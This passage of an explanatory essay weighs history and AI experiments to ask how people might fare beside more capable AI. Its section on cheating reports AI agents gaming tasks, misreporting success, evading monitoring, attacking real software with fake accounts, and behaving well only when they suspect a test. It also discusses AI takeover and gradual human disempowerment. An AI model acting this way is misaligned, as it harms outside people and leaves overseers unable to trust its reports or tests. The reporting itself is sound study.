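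The Acadians also got their farmland without taking anyone else's. They built earth dykes about five feet high to keep the sea out of the coastal marshes, and left the wooded uplands and valleys to the Mi'kmaq, who preferred to hunt, fish and forage there. The dykes took so much work that the Acadians had a lot to lose in a war, which made their promise to stay on the coast easier to believe.

I suspect the marshes mattered more than the lack of a government. The settlers could become rich without taking what their neighbours used, and few settlers elsewhere had that option. Candela and Geloso also mention a fact that their theory doesn't easily explain. Between 1776 and 1867, when the British government managed relations with Native nations in Canada, conflicts there were fewer and milder than in the United States. The British government had to pay for any war and wanted Native allies, so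 it had reason to avoid fighting. A strong state may therefore keep the peace if the people who decide on war also have to pay for it.

The evidence of gains is stronger for the Acadians than for the Mi'kmaq. Candela and Geloso estimate that the average Acadian in 1701 was 66 to 106 percent richer than the average settler in Quebec. They have no such figures for the Mi'kmaq, but infer that the Mi'kmaq probably gained because the fur trade benefited Native people around Hudson Bay.

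A stronger outside power ended the arrangement in 1755. New England settlers had wanted the Acadians' farms for decades. Led by the governor of Massachusetts and without clear support from London, British forces deported about 7,000 Acadians, and another 3,500 or so fled. The Mi'kmaq now faced settlers backed by a government and an army. Colonial officials regularly sided with the settlers in land disputes, and settlers built shipyards, mills and farms on the sites of Mi'kmaw villages. The British later set up reservations and gradually shrank them.

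The new owners of the Acadians' land gained less than they expected. Forest and marsh had reclaimed much of the farmland before they arrived, and the people who knew how to drain it were gone. One historian thinks the region's economy did not grow again until the 1850s. Much of Acadia's wealth had been in the skill of its people, which nobody could seize by deporting them. This did not save the Acadians, because the people who wanted their land either did not understand it or did not care.

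### Copying the stronger side

Some weaker societies have gained by learning what made others strong. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with four warships and demanded that it open its ports. Japan had kept out nearly all foreign trade for two centuries and had no ships that could resist him. It soon had to sign treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. After 1868 a new government under the Meiji emperor sent officials abroad to study, hired foreign engineers and teachers, and built railways, schools and a modern army. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Japan's average income nearly doubled between 1870 and 1913. Japan had ended the foreigners' exemption from its courts by 1899, and it defeated Russia in 1905.

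Trade seems to have provided only a small part of this gain. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) used Japanese prices from before and after the opening to calculate that trade would have made the country better off in the early 1850s by at most 8 or 9 percent of national income. Most of the later growth must have come from other changes, including foreign methods Japan adopted, much as Romer's theory of shared ideas would predict.

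Japan kept its own government throughout, so it could choose what to adopt and who would benefit. It could also catch up, because its engineers could learn in a few years to build steamships as good as Britain's. People could not catch up with a superintelligence this way, because no amount of study would let them think as fast. Once Japan was stronger, it took over weaker neighbours itself, acquiring Taiwan in 1895 and annexing Korea in 1910.

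Most colonised peoples had much less choice. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) argue that the rules colonisers set up still affect incomes today. Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and made property secure there, at least for themselves. Where many died of disease, they tended to set up regimes that extracted wealth for a few. To separate cause from effect, the economists used early death rates among Europeans in 64 former colonies, assuming that these rates affect modern incomes only through institutions. They calculated that institutions as good as Chile's could eventually make Nigeria up to seven times as rich.

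Critics have attacked both the data and the theory. The economist David Albouy showed in 2012 that 36 of the 64 countries had death rates borrowed from elsewhere, and that some figures came from soldiers on campaign and others from troops in barracks. After correcting these problems, he found that the death rates predict institutions too weakly to support firm conclusions. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that their result holds if they cap the most extreme death rates. Glaeser and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, object that settlers brought their education as well as their laws, so researchers can't use the death rates to separate the two effects.

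Even if the theory is right, it does not measure what happened to the weaker party, because a country's average income can rise for centuries after its original owners have lost the country. The United States is rich and counts as a success for good institutions, but Native Americans are among its poorest groups. The places where Native populations were densest in 1500 are still densely populated, though mostly by the descendants of other people.

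### Being useful to people

Other species have had no treaties at all. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, reported in 2019 that human activity had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since 1500, roughly 1 percent of those known. Most have survived, but a species can survive with far fewer members. *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that wild land mammals now have about a seventh of the total mass they had before people spread across the world, though a changing climate may have contributed to some of the early losses. Over the same period, the mass of all mammals, including people and their livestock, has risen about fourfold. The total grew while wild land mammals lost most of theirs, as in the case where a stronger party seizes resources and puts them to better use.

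Greenspoon and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, give these estimates for the present.

| Group | Millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 |
| People | 390 |
| Livestock and other domestic mammals | 630 |

Cattle alone weigh about 420 million tonnes, 21 times as much as all wild land mammals. Domestic dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals. So large animals have most reliably become numerous by being useful to people or by being good companions.

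A species' population size is a poor measure of how well its members live. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, which makes them one of the most numerous birds in history. Farmers usually kill meat chickens at around six weeks old, although a chicken can live for several years. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles et al., 2008) examined 51,000 birds in British flocks shortly before slaughter. More than a quarter walked poorly, and about 3 percent could hardly walk, largely because breeders had selected them for rapid growth. Hatcheries also kill billions of male chicks every year because they don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

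Chicken farmers feed their birds, keep them warm and vaccinate them, much as Thompson's slave-owning AI would look after people. Farmers also profit from breeding birds whose legs can barely carry them. An AI that needed human labour might similarly gain from changing people to suit the work.

People can nearly wipe out a species even when it is useful to them. American bison hides sold for up to $3.50 each, but a hunter who spared a bison only left it for the next hunter. Some army commanders also welcomed the slaughter because the Plains nations depended on bison for food. The herds fell from perhaps 30 million animals to around a thousand by the late 1880s. Cattle multiplied because they had owners who would profit from next year's calves, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. Mancur Olson drew a similar distinction between a settled robber, who gains by leaving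 people enough to keep producing, and a passing one, who has no reason to leave them anything.

People sometimes protect animals they have no use for. Bolam and colleagues (2021) estimate in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* that conservation has saved between 28 and 48 species since 1993, while about 15 others died out. This supports Christiano's view that even slight concern can be enough to save a species. But conservation began only after people had taken most of the land, and it generally aims to preserve species rather than give each animal a good life.

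### What carries over to AI

In these cases the weaker side generally did best when the stronger side wanted something that only living, willing people could supply, such as furs or the products of a trading port, and worst when the stronger side wanted land. An AI that wanted ideas or cooperation from people would be more like the fur traders, while one that wanted sites for power stations would be more like the miners in California. Which it resembled would depend on its goals and how much it still needed people, and it differs from every earlier stronger party in these respects.

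The most hopeful difference from these historical cases is that people build and train AI systems. No conquered nation could choose its conquerors' values, test them beforehand and discard the ones it didn't like. The nearest precedent is the breeding of wolves into dogs, but the breeders understood far more than the wolves did and had thousands of years to correct their mistakes. People training a superintelligence would be less capable than it and might have only one attempt.

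People and AI systems can talk to each other, unlike people and ants. But the Cherokee and the Sioux could negotiate with the United States too, and they had no way to make it keep its promises.

For now, AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and repair power lines. Early settlers depended on their Native American neighbours too, and the young United States thought it cheaper to buy land than to fight for it. The treaties Spirling studied begin in 1784 and turn harsher in the 1820s, so the Native nations had roughly forty years of better terms. If AI's dependence ends when robots can run mines and factories, the favourable period for people could be much shorter, and any protections would have to keep working after it ended.

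AI systems could multiply faster than settlers did because they can be copied. The settler population of the United States grew about thirteenfold in 90 years, doubling roughly every 24 years. If chip factories allowed the number of running AI systems to double every year, the same growth would take less than four years. Copies would also be fully trained from the start, whereas a settler's child needed many years to grow up. A weaker group that could adapt to a slow change in its neighbours' numbers might not have time to adapt to one this fast.

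Eventually AI might need nothing from people. Even the worst colonisers were the same species as the people they colonised. Some married into those peoples, and some had critics at home who sided with the colonised, which reduces violence in Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model. An AI would have no such ties unless its training created them. But it would not carry smallpox, which caused many of the deaths in the Americas, and it would not need farmland. It could put its machines in deserts or in space and leave people alone, as the Acadians left the uplands to the Mi'kmaq, if it accepted the extra cost.

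### How few cases there are

The encounters that people cite are not a fair sample, so counting them would not give reliable odds. Candela and Geloso chose Acadia because it was exceptional, and economists study Meiji Japan because it succeeded. Encounters that ended quickly leave fewer records and fewer descendants to describe them. Far fewer people have heard of the Moriori, for example, than of Japan. In 1835 about 900 Māori with guns landed on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where some 1,700 Moriori lived. The Moriori had long forbidden killing in war, and they decided to offer peace and a share of the land. The newcomers killed many of them and enslaved the rest, and by the early 1860s only about 100 Moriori remained.

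The cases are also much less independent than they look. Spirling's 600 agreements all involve the same stronger party on one continent. The 64 former colonies had a handful of European rulers with similar weapons, ships and beliefs. Humanity is the only example of how a much more capable species affects others. Suppose the evidence amounts to four independent cases, and the weaker side did badly in all of them. That would happen one time in 16 even if the chance of a bad outcome were only 50 percent. Such a record should worry us, but four cases are too few to tell whether the chance is 70 percent or 99 percent.

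None of these encounters closely resembles one between people and more capable AI systems. The Māori and the Moriori had shared ancestors only a few centuries earlier, and the difference between them was guns and the willingness to use them. Settlers and Native nations likewise differed in numbers, weapons, organisation and resistance to disease, so their encounters are evidence about power more than about capability. People are far more capable than animals, but the animals could not bargain, train their rulers or ask what they intended. In no recorded encounter did a far more capable mind meet a weaker group that could do all three.

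## What do tests of present AI systems show about unequal ability?

No AI system in use today could overpower humanity, but some systems bargain much better than others, and some are more persuasive than any person researchers have tested them against. Researchers can repeat an encounter between unequal sides hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, which is impossible with historical cases such as Acadia. But the stakes are much smaller in experiments, and the rules usually stop the stronger side from taking anything it hasn't bought.

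### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long second-hand market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude, the company's AI model, first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents wrote advertisements, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees, who met at the end to hand over the real goods.

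Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the versions differed or which one would count. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, people with better agents were no more likely to have better things to sell.

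In the version that counted, where every agent used Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic compared sales of the same items across all four versions and estimated that a seller got $2.68 more with Opus than with Haiku, and a buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20. In one case the same person sold the same broken bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

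Suppose a seller would accept $6 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $20. Any sale creates a surplus of $14. At a price of $12, the seller gains $6 and the buyer $8. If the buyer has a weaker agent and pays $14.45, the seller gains $8.45 and the buyer $5.55. The buyer is still better off than without the lamp, but about 30 percent of the buyer's $8 gain has gone to the seller.

The real surplus is uncertain, because short interviews give only a rough idea of what people want. One agent, for example, bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already had. But most participants said they would take part again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service, which suggests that the trades created value. People with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Since someone who has bought one bike seldom needs another, some of those extra deals may have replaced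 deals that people with Haiku would have made.

People with the weaker agent don't seem to have noticed. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning that it favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Unfair deals could also average near 4 if some favoured one side and some the other. Anthropic also asked people to rank the results they got in each version. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku. A survey of 28 people would usually fail to detect a real preference of 60 to 40, so the evidence that people couldn't tell is weaker than the evidence that they lost money.

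Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no clear difference to the prices they got. Better instructions therefore probably couldn't have made up for a weaker model.

In Project Deal, the agents could not take a bike without paying for it, and they could always refuse to trade. The results therefore show how ability affects the division of gains from trade when property is secure, but not whether a more capable agent would respect unprotected property.

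### Bargaining skill and bargaining position

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found larger differences in a simulated supply chain, where one model sold to another and each had private information. The table shows how much each model in a pair earned as the seller.

| Pair | First model's earnings as seller | Second model's earnings as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | $931 | $680 |
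| GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max | $616 | $467 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max | $587 | $315 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | $843 | $711 |

In the top row, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned $251 more than its smaller version. The other rows compare the leading models of different companies, and Gemini's lead over Qwen was slightly bigger than GPT-5.2's lead. Some companies' models tend to give way to buyers, so how well a model bargains depends on its habits as well as its general capability.

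Comparing models from a single company removes some of these differences in style. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated a zero-sum consumer market and found that larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen got better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and as sellers.

Other experiments don't fit this pattern. In *LLM Rationalis* (2025), models bargained over a house for which the buyer could pay at most $235,000. In one version, the buyer had no other house to consider and a family impatient to move. GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, often captured the whole surplus as seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even when it was in the stronger position. Some models settled at around $225,000, the buyer's target price, whatever the circumstances. In Fearon's theory, a party with a better outside option gets a better deal, but these models didn't use theirs.

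Better information doesn't always help either. In *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), two copies of the same model bargained, and the copy with less information often did better, possibly because an agent that knows a profitable deal exists settles for it instead of holding out for more. When copies of GPT-5.2 could exchange offers but not messages, uninformed buyers lost about half of their advantage, while uninformed sellers kept most of theirs. A much smaller model did not show the effect. Since both sides always had the same ability, the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would have exploited what it knew.

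*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports a more basic weakness. Leading models accepted deals that left them worse off, and failed to walk away when no deal could benefit both sides. The paper attributes this to early training, which rewards models for being agreeable. Ricardo's law protects a weaker party from losing by trade only if that party refuses bad offers, so someone whose agent can't refuse them loses this protection even if nobody uses force.

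### Sharing and free-riding

Economists often study cooperation with a public goods game. Suppose four players have 100 points each. They can put points into a common fund, which doubles in value and is then shared equally. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 200 points. If one keeps its points while the others contribute, it ends with 250 and they end with 150 each. If all four keep their points, each ends with 100.

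*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which reasons at length before it answers. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less and benefited from what GPT-4o put in. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less in total, partly because GPT-4o began contributing less too. Google's reasoning model also cooperated less than its ordinary one.

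Punishing players who don't contribute can sustain cooperation among people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave models that option and found that ordinary models cooperated about as well as people do, while cooperation often collapsed among reasoning models. It is unclear whether reasoning makes models less willing to punish. In *Spontaneous Giving*, the reasoning models from Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek punished less than the ordinary ones in one game but more in two others.

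An earlier experiment with a shared resource had nearly the opposite result. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti and colleagues had groups of models fish from a lake that would run out of fish if they caught too many. Only the most capable models of the time ever kept it stocked, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

The two kinds of game reward different behaviour. A model that overfishes soon has nothing left to catch, so looking ahead gives it a reason to hold back, and the models could discuss limits with one another. In a public goods game, a player always gains immediately by keeping its points. More capable models may be better at finding the strategy that each game rewards. If so, people would do better to set up situations that reward cooperation than to hope that more capable models will be more generous. But all these models are at least a year and a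 half old, and newer ones may play differently because of changes in training.

### Persuasion

People protect their interests partly through elections, protest and the courts, so an AI much better than people at changing minds could gain power without fighting or buying anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations.

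In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British political policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours. They then trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but the AI still moved people 4.1 points further than they did.

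The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. So it seems to have had many more arguments rather than irresistible ones. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

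AI also did better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to give real money. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

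The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to persuade. They recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally.

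This covert persuasion changed support for basic income by about 1 percentage point, and the error range included zero. A single openly persuasive conversation changed support by 21 points in another group. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten people in its group never encountered the subject. Even those who did changed their minds much less than people who had the open conversation. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

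An AI can therefore be far more persuasive than people and still have little influence, because it can't easily get people to have the right conversation. Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. An AI company, or an AI with its own aims, could also train the chatbot to persuade, or could choose which sources it used. Small effects could still matter in politics. If half of all voters used a chatbot and it moved one in a hundred of those users from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by one percentage point.

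Persuasiveness also varies among leading models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of them on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's were the most persuasive. Whoever controls the most persuasive model may therefore have an advantage over rivals whose AI is nearly as capable.

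### Cheating and harm to other people

Bargaining experiments can't show whether an agent would take something it had no right to, but tests of cheating come closer. Testers give an agent an ordinary task that it could complete more easily by breaking a rule, sometimes in a way that harms someone else. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

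That example comes from the security company Gray Swan, which runs each model through 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave these results in December 2026.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

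The first three are among the most capable models available to the public, yet one cheated ten times as often as another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating in hacking exercises sometimes tried to cheat, and concludes that the way a company trains a model makes a substantial difference. This is encouraging because it means greater capability needn't bring more cheating. But a more capable model could do more damage each time it cheated and hide its cheating better.

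The most serious case so far began with one of these exercises in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

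The model's assigned goal was trivial and unrelated to the person, but it tried to gain influence over them because this seemed useful for the task. This is a small example of how an unrelated goal can lead an agent to seek power.

AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often decided, for reasons that made no sense, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. So a model can recognise a harm when asked about it and still cause it. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

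A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated outsiders more often than the company's earlier models. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, but deleting a colleague's file and attacking a stranger's software may also be separate behaviors that need separate tests.

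Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models and found that some that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. Training may suppress cheating only while a model can still succeed honestly, which is worrying because people will give the hardest tasks to the most capable models. But simple changes that made the shortcuts harder to use cut cheating by 88 percent, and the models completed just as many tasks.

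Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible checks would count, 33 percent cheated without seeing another agent do it. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Tests of one agent at a time could therefore greatly underestimate how often agents in a large group would cheat.

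Even at a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, a million agents each doing one task a day would cheat 8,000 times a day. Most ordinary tasks offer less temptation than Gray Swan's scenarios, but serious misbehaviour also occurs in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions. In about 2 percent of them the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2 percent it evaded monitoring, for example by claiming an approval it didn't have.

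### Good behaviour in a test

In all these experiments, the most an agent could win was a better price, more points or a completed task. The models of conflict suggest that an agent's behaviour could change sharply if it could win far more. In the version of Saklakov's example where a takeover can fail, the AI rebels only if its chance of success is above about 51 percent. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance would always cooperate, and so would an AI that cared about people. The obvious test to tell them apart, giving each a real chance of taking over, would be reckless.

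Researchers can instead make an AI believe that it has such a chance, but a capable model may recognise the deception. Suppose a model cheats in 20 percent of tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will cheat in only 2 percent of tests. If it also mistakes one real task in ten for a test, it will cheat in 18 percent of real tasks.

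Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in the simulations of the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. Better training would be real progress on the problem, but if the models behaved well only because they detected a test, companies might release them with too much confidence.

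A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise before attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model holds that belief. In the July incident the target was a real person, and the model's belief that the person was simulated would not have made its malicious code less harmful.

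## Could people lose out without any conflict?

People could lose most of their influence over the future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, without cheating or attacking anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this might happen, starting with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do.

People steer these institutions partly on purpose, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the institutions can't run without their work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than elections do. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

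### When institutions stop needing people

People in a rich city can buy coffee because farmers, sailors and baristas work for wages. Customers can pay for it mostly because someone pays for their work too. If companies replace workers with AI, less money goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what those workers would have bought.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and staff. A government funded by taxes on wages gains when its citizens are healthy and educated. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did the policing, a government would have much less to lose by neglecting or mistreating its citizens.

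Ideas also used to spread only through human attention and speech, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another could keep a harmful ideology going no matter how much it hurt people.

Trouble in one institution can spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, which can produce laws and attitudes that favour more automation. Nobody has to want the final result for this to happen, because firms and countries compete. A firm whose staff review every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country that insists on human officers may fall behind one that doesn't.

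In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people keep getting richer while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the more severe one, people can no longer afford land, energy or food. The milder outcome could last a long time and look like success. Similarly, many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, but their nations have little say in the countries around them.

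This outcome fits neither of the simple arguments about capable neighbours. Nobody attacks anyone, and total wealth grows, perhaps enormously. But shares of political power always sum to one, so unlike wealth, they can't all grow at once. Suppose a parliament of 100 members admits 900 more. The country may become much richer, but the original members now have 10 percent of the votes instead of all of them.

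The weakest part of the argument is the idea that being needed keeps people safe. The rubber companies in the Congo Free State needed villagers and still terrorised them. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need from them, as strikers and conscripts sometimes can. People would still be worse off if they had nothing to withhold.

People might also lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how chatbot users give up their own judgement, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. If the assistants pulled a team's work away from what its human members valued, and the team still outperformed people working alone, important work could drift away from human values without any sign of it in employment figures.

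### Lessons from oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most of their citizens' work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future AI economy to countries that live on oil or minerals. Such countries often do worse than others. Economists call this pattern the resource curse, and Paul Krugman's newsletter calls the idea familiar but controversial.

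Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to build schools, because better schools don't produce more oil. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but that won't keep schools open if nobody with money gains from paying for them.

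Part of the controversy over the resource curse is about whether growing oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, argues that it does not have to, citing the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway. This does little to weaken Drago and Laine's argument, which is about what governments have reason to do with the money.

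Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their citizens. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes from natural resources, a little over $8,000 per person, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who argue that autocrats share oil money when they fear a revolt. AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

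Norway is the best counterexample. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, and the country has some of the world's highest living standards. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service and little corruption when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

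Norway shows that good institutions can share out a windfall, but it is a much weaker test of whether they would survive once people were no longer needed. Oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, compared with 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians still staff the army, the courts and the tax office. Unlike oil, AI could take over those jobs, and it won't run out.

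### Who would own the machines?

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive half. AI then raises output tenfold, while workers' share falls to 2 percent. Total wages fall from 50 to 20 units, and owners' income rises from 50 to 980.

What happens to most people depends on what they own and how the government taxes it. Suppose the least wealthy 90 percent of the population earn 80 percent of all wages. The table shows their combined income if they own various shares of the capital. In the last column, the government takes a tenth of all income from capital and divides it equally among everyone.

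| Capital they own | Income before AI | Income after, no tax | Income after, with tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 16 | 104 |
| 1% | 40.5 | 26 | 113 |
| 10% | 45 | 114 | 192 |

They lose income without the tax unless they own at least 2.6 percent of the capital. With the tax, their income at least doubles even if they own no capital. But their share of all income falls in every case. In the bottom row, it falls from 45 percent to 19 percent even with the tax, so although they would be four times as rich, they could still be outspent in every election campaign.

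In practice, ownership is very uneven. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 percent owned no shares in 2022. Poorer households that do have wealth hold about half of it in property, usually their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making robots, so its value is unlikely to keep pace with an AI company's. The fastest-growing companies may also stay closed to small investors. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

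Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening. As in Restrepo's model, the owners' share of income approaches 100 percent once machines can do all the work. Those who start out richest and save the most would eventually own nearly everything. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine foreign equipment with their own underused labour.

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that owners of capital would ever receive nearly all income. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that this could happen only if people had no comparative advantage in anything or if capital kept accumulating forever. Accumulation stops when new machines no longer earn enough to attract savers, and fast progress brings that point closer by making last year's machines obsolete. Owners might then receive 60 or 70 percent of income, and workers the rest.

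This matters greatly for wages. If output rises tenfold from 100 units and labour's share falls from 50 to 30 percent, total wages rise from 50 to 300 units. Wages would fall only if labour's share dropped below 5 percent. Albrecht's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that most people would become poorer. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would lose influence, since even in his intermediate case their share of income would be well below today's.

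### Workers' share in 2026

The 50 percent in the example is close to the current US figure. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half.

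Nobody knows how much of this is due to AI. By another measure, labour's share fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes the Federal Reserve's Barr as saying that this share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. That was more than 20 years before ChatGPT. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the long decline reflects automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record their income.

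Recent productivity growth doesn't settle the matter either. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). But the figures do show that labour's share of income can fall for a generation without a revolt or large-scale redistribution.

### Can governments tax the owners?

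Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital. They think redistribution would become easier in one respect, as long as democracy lasted. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn partly to encourage hard work, but robots don't need that incentive. Voters also tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than wages.

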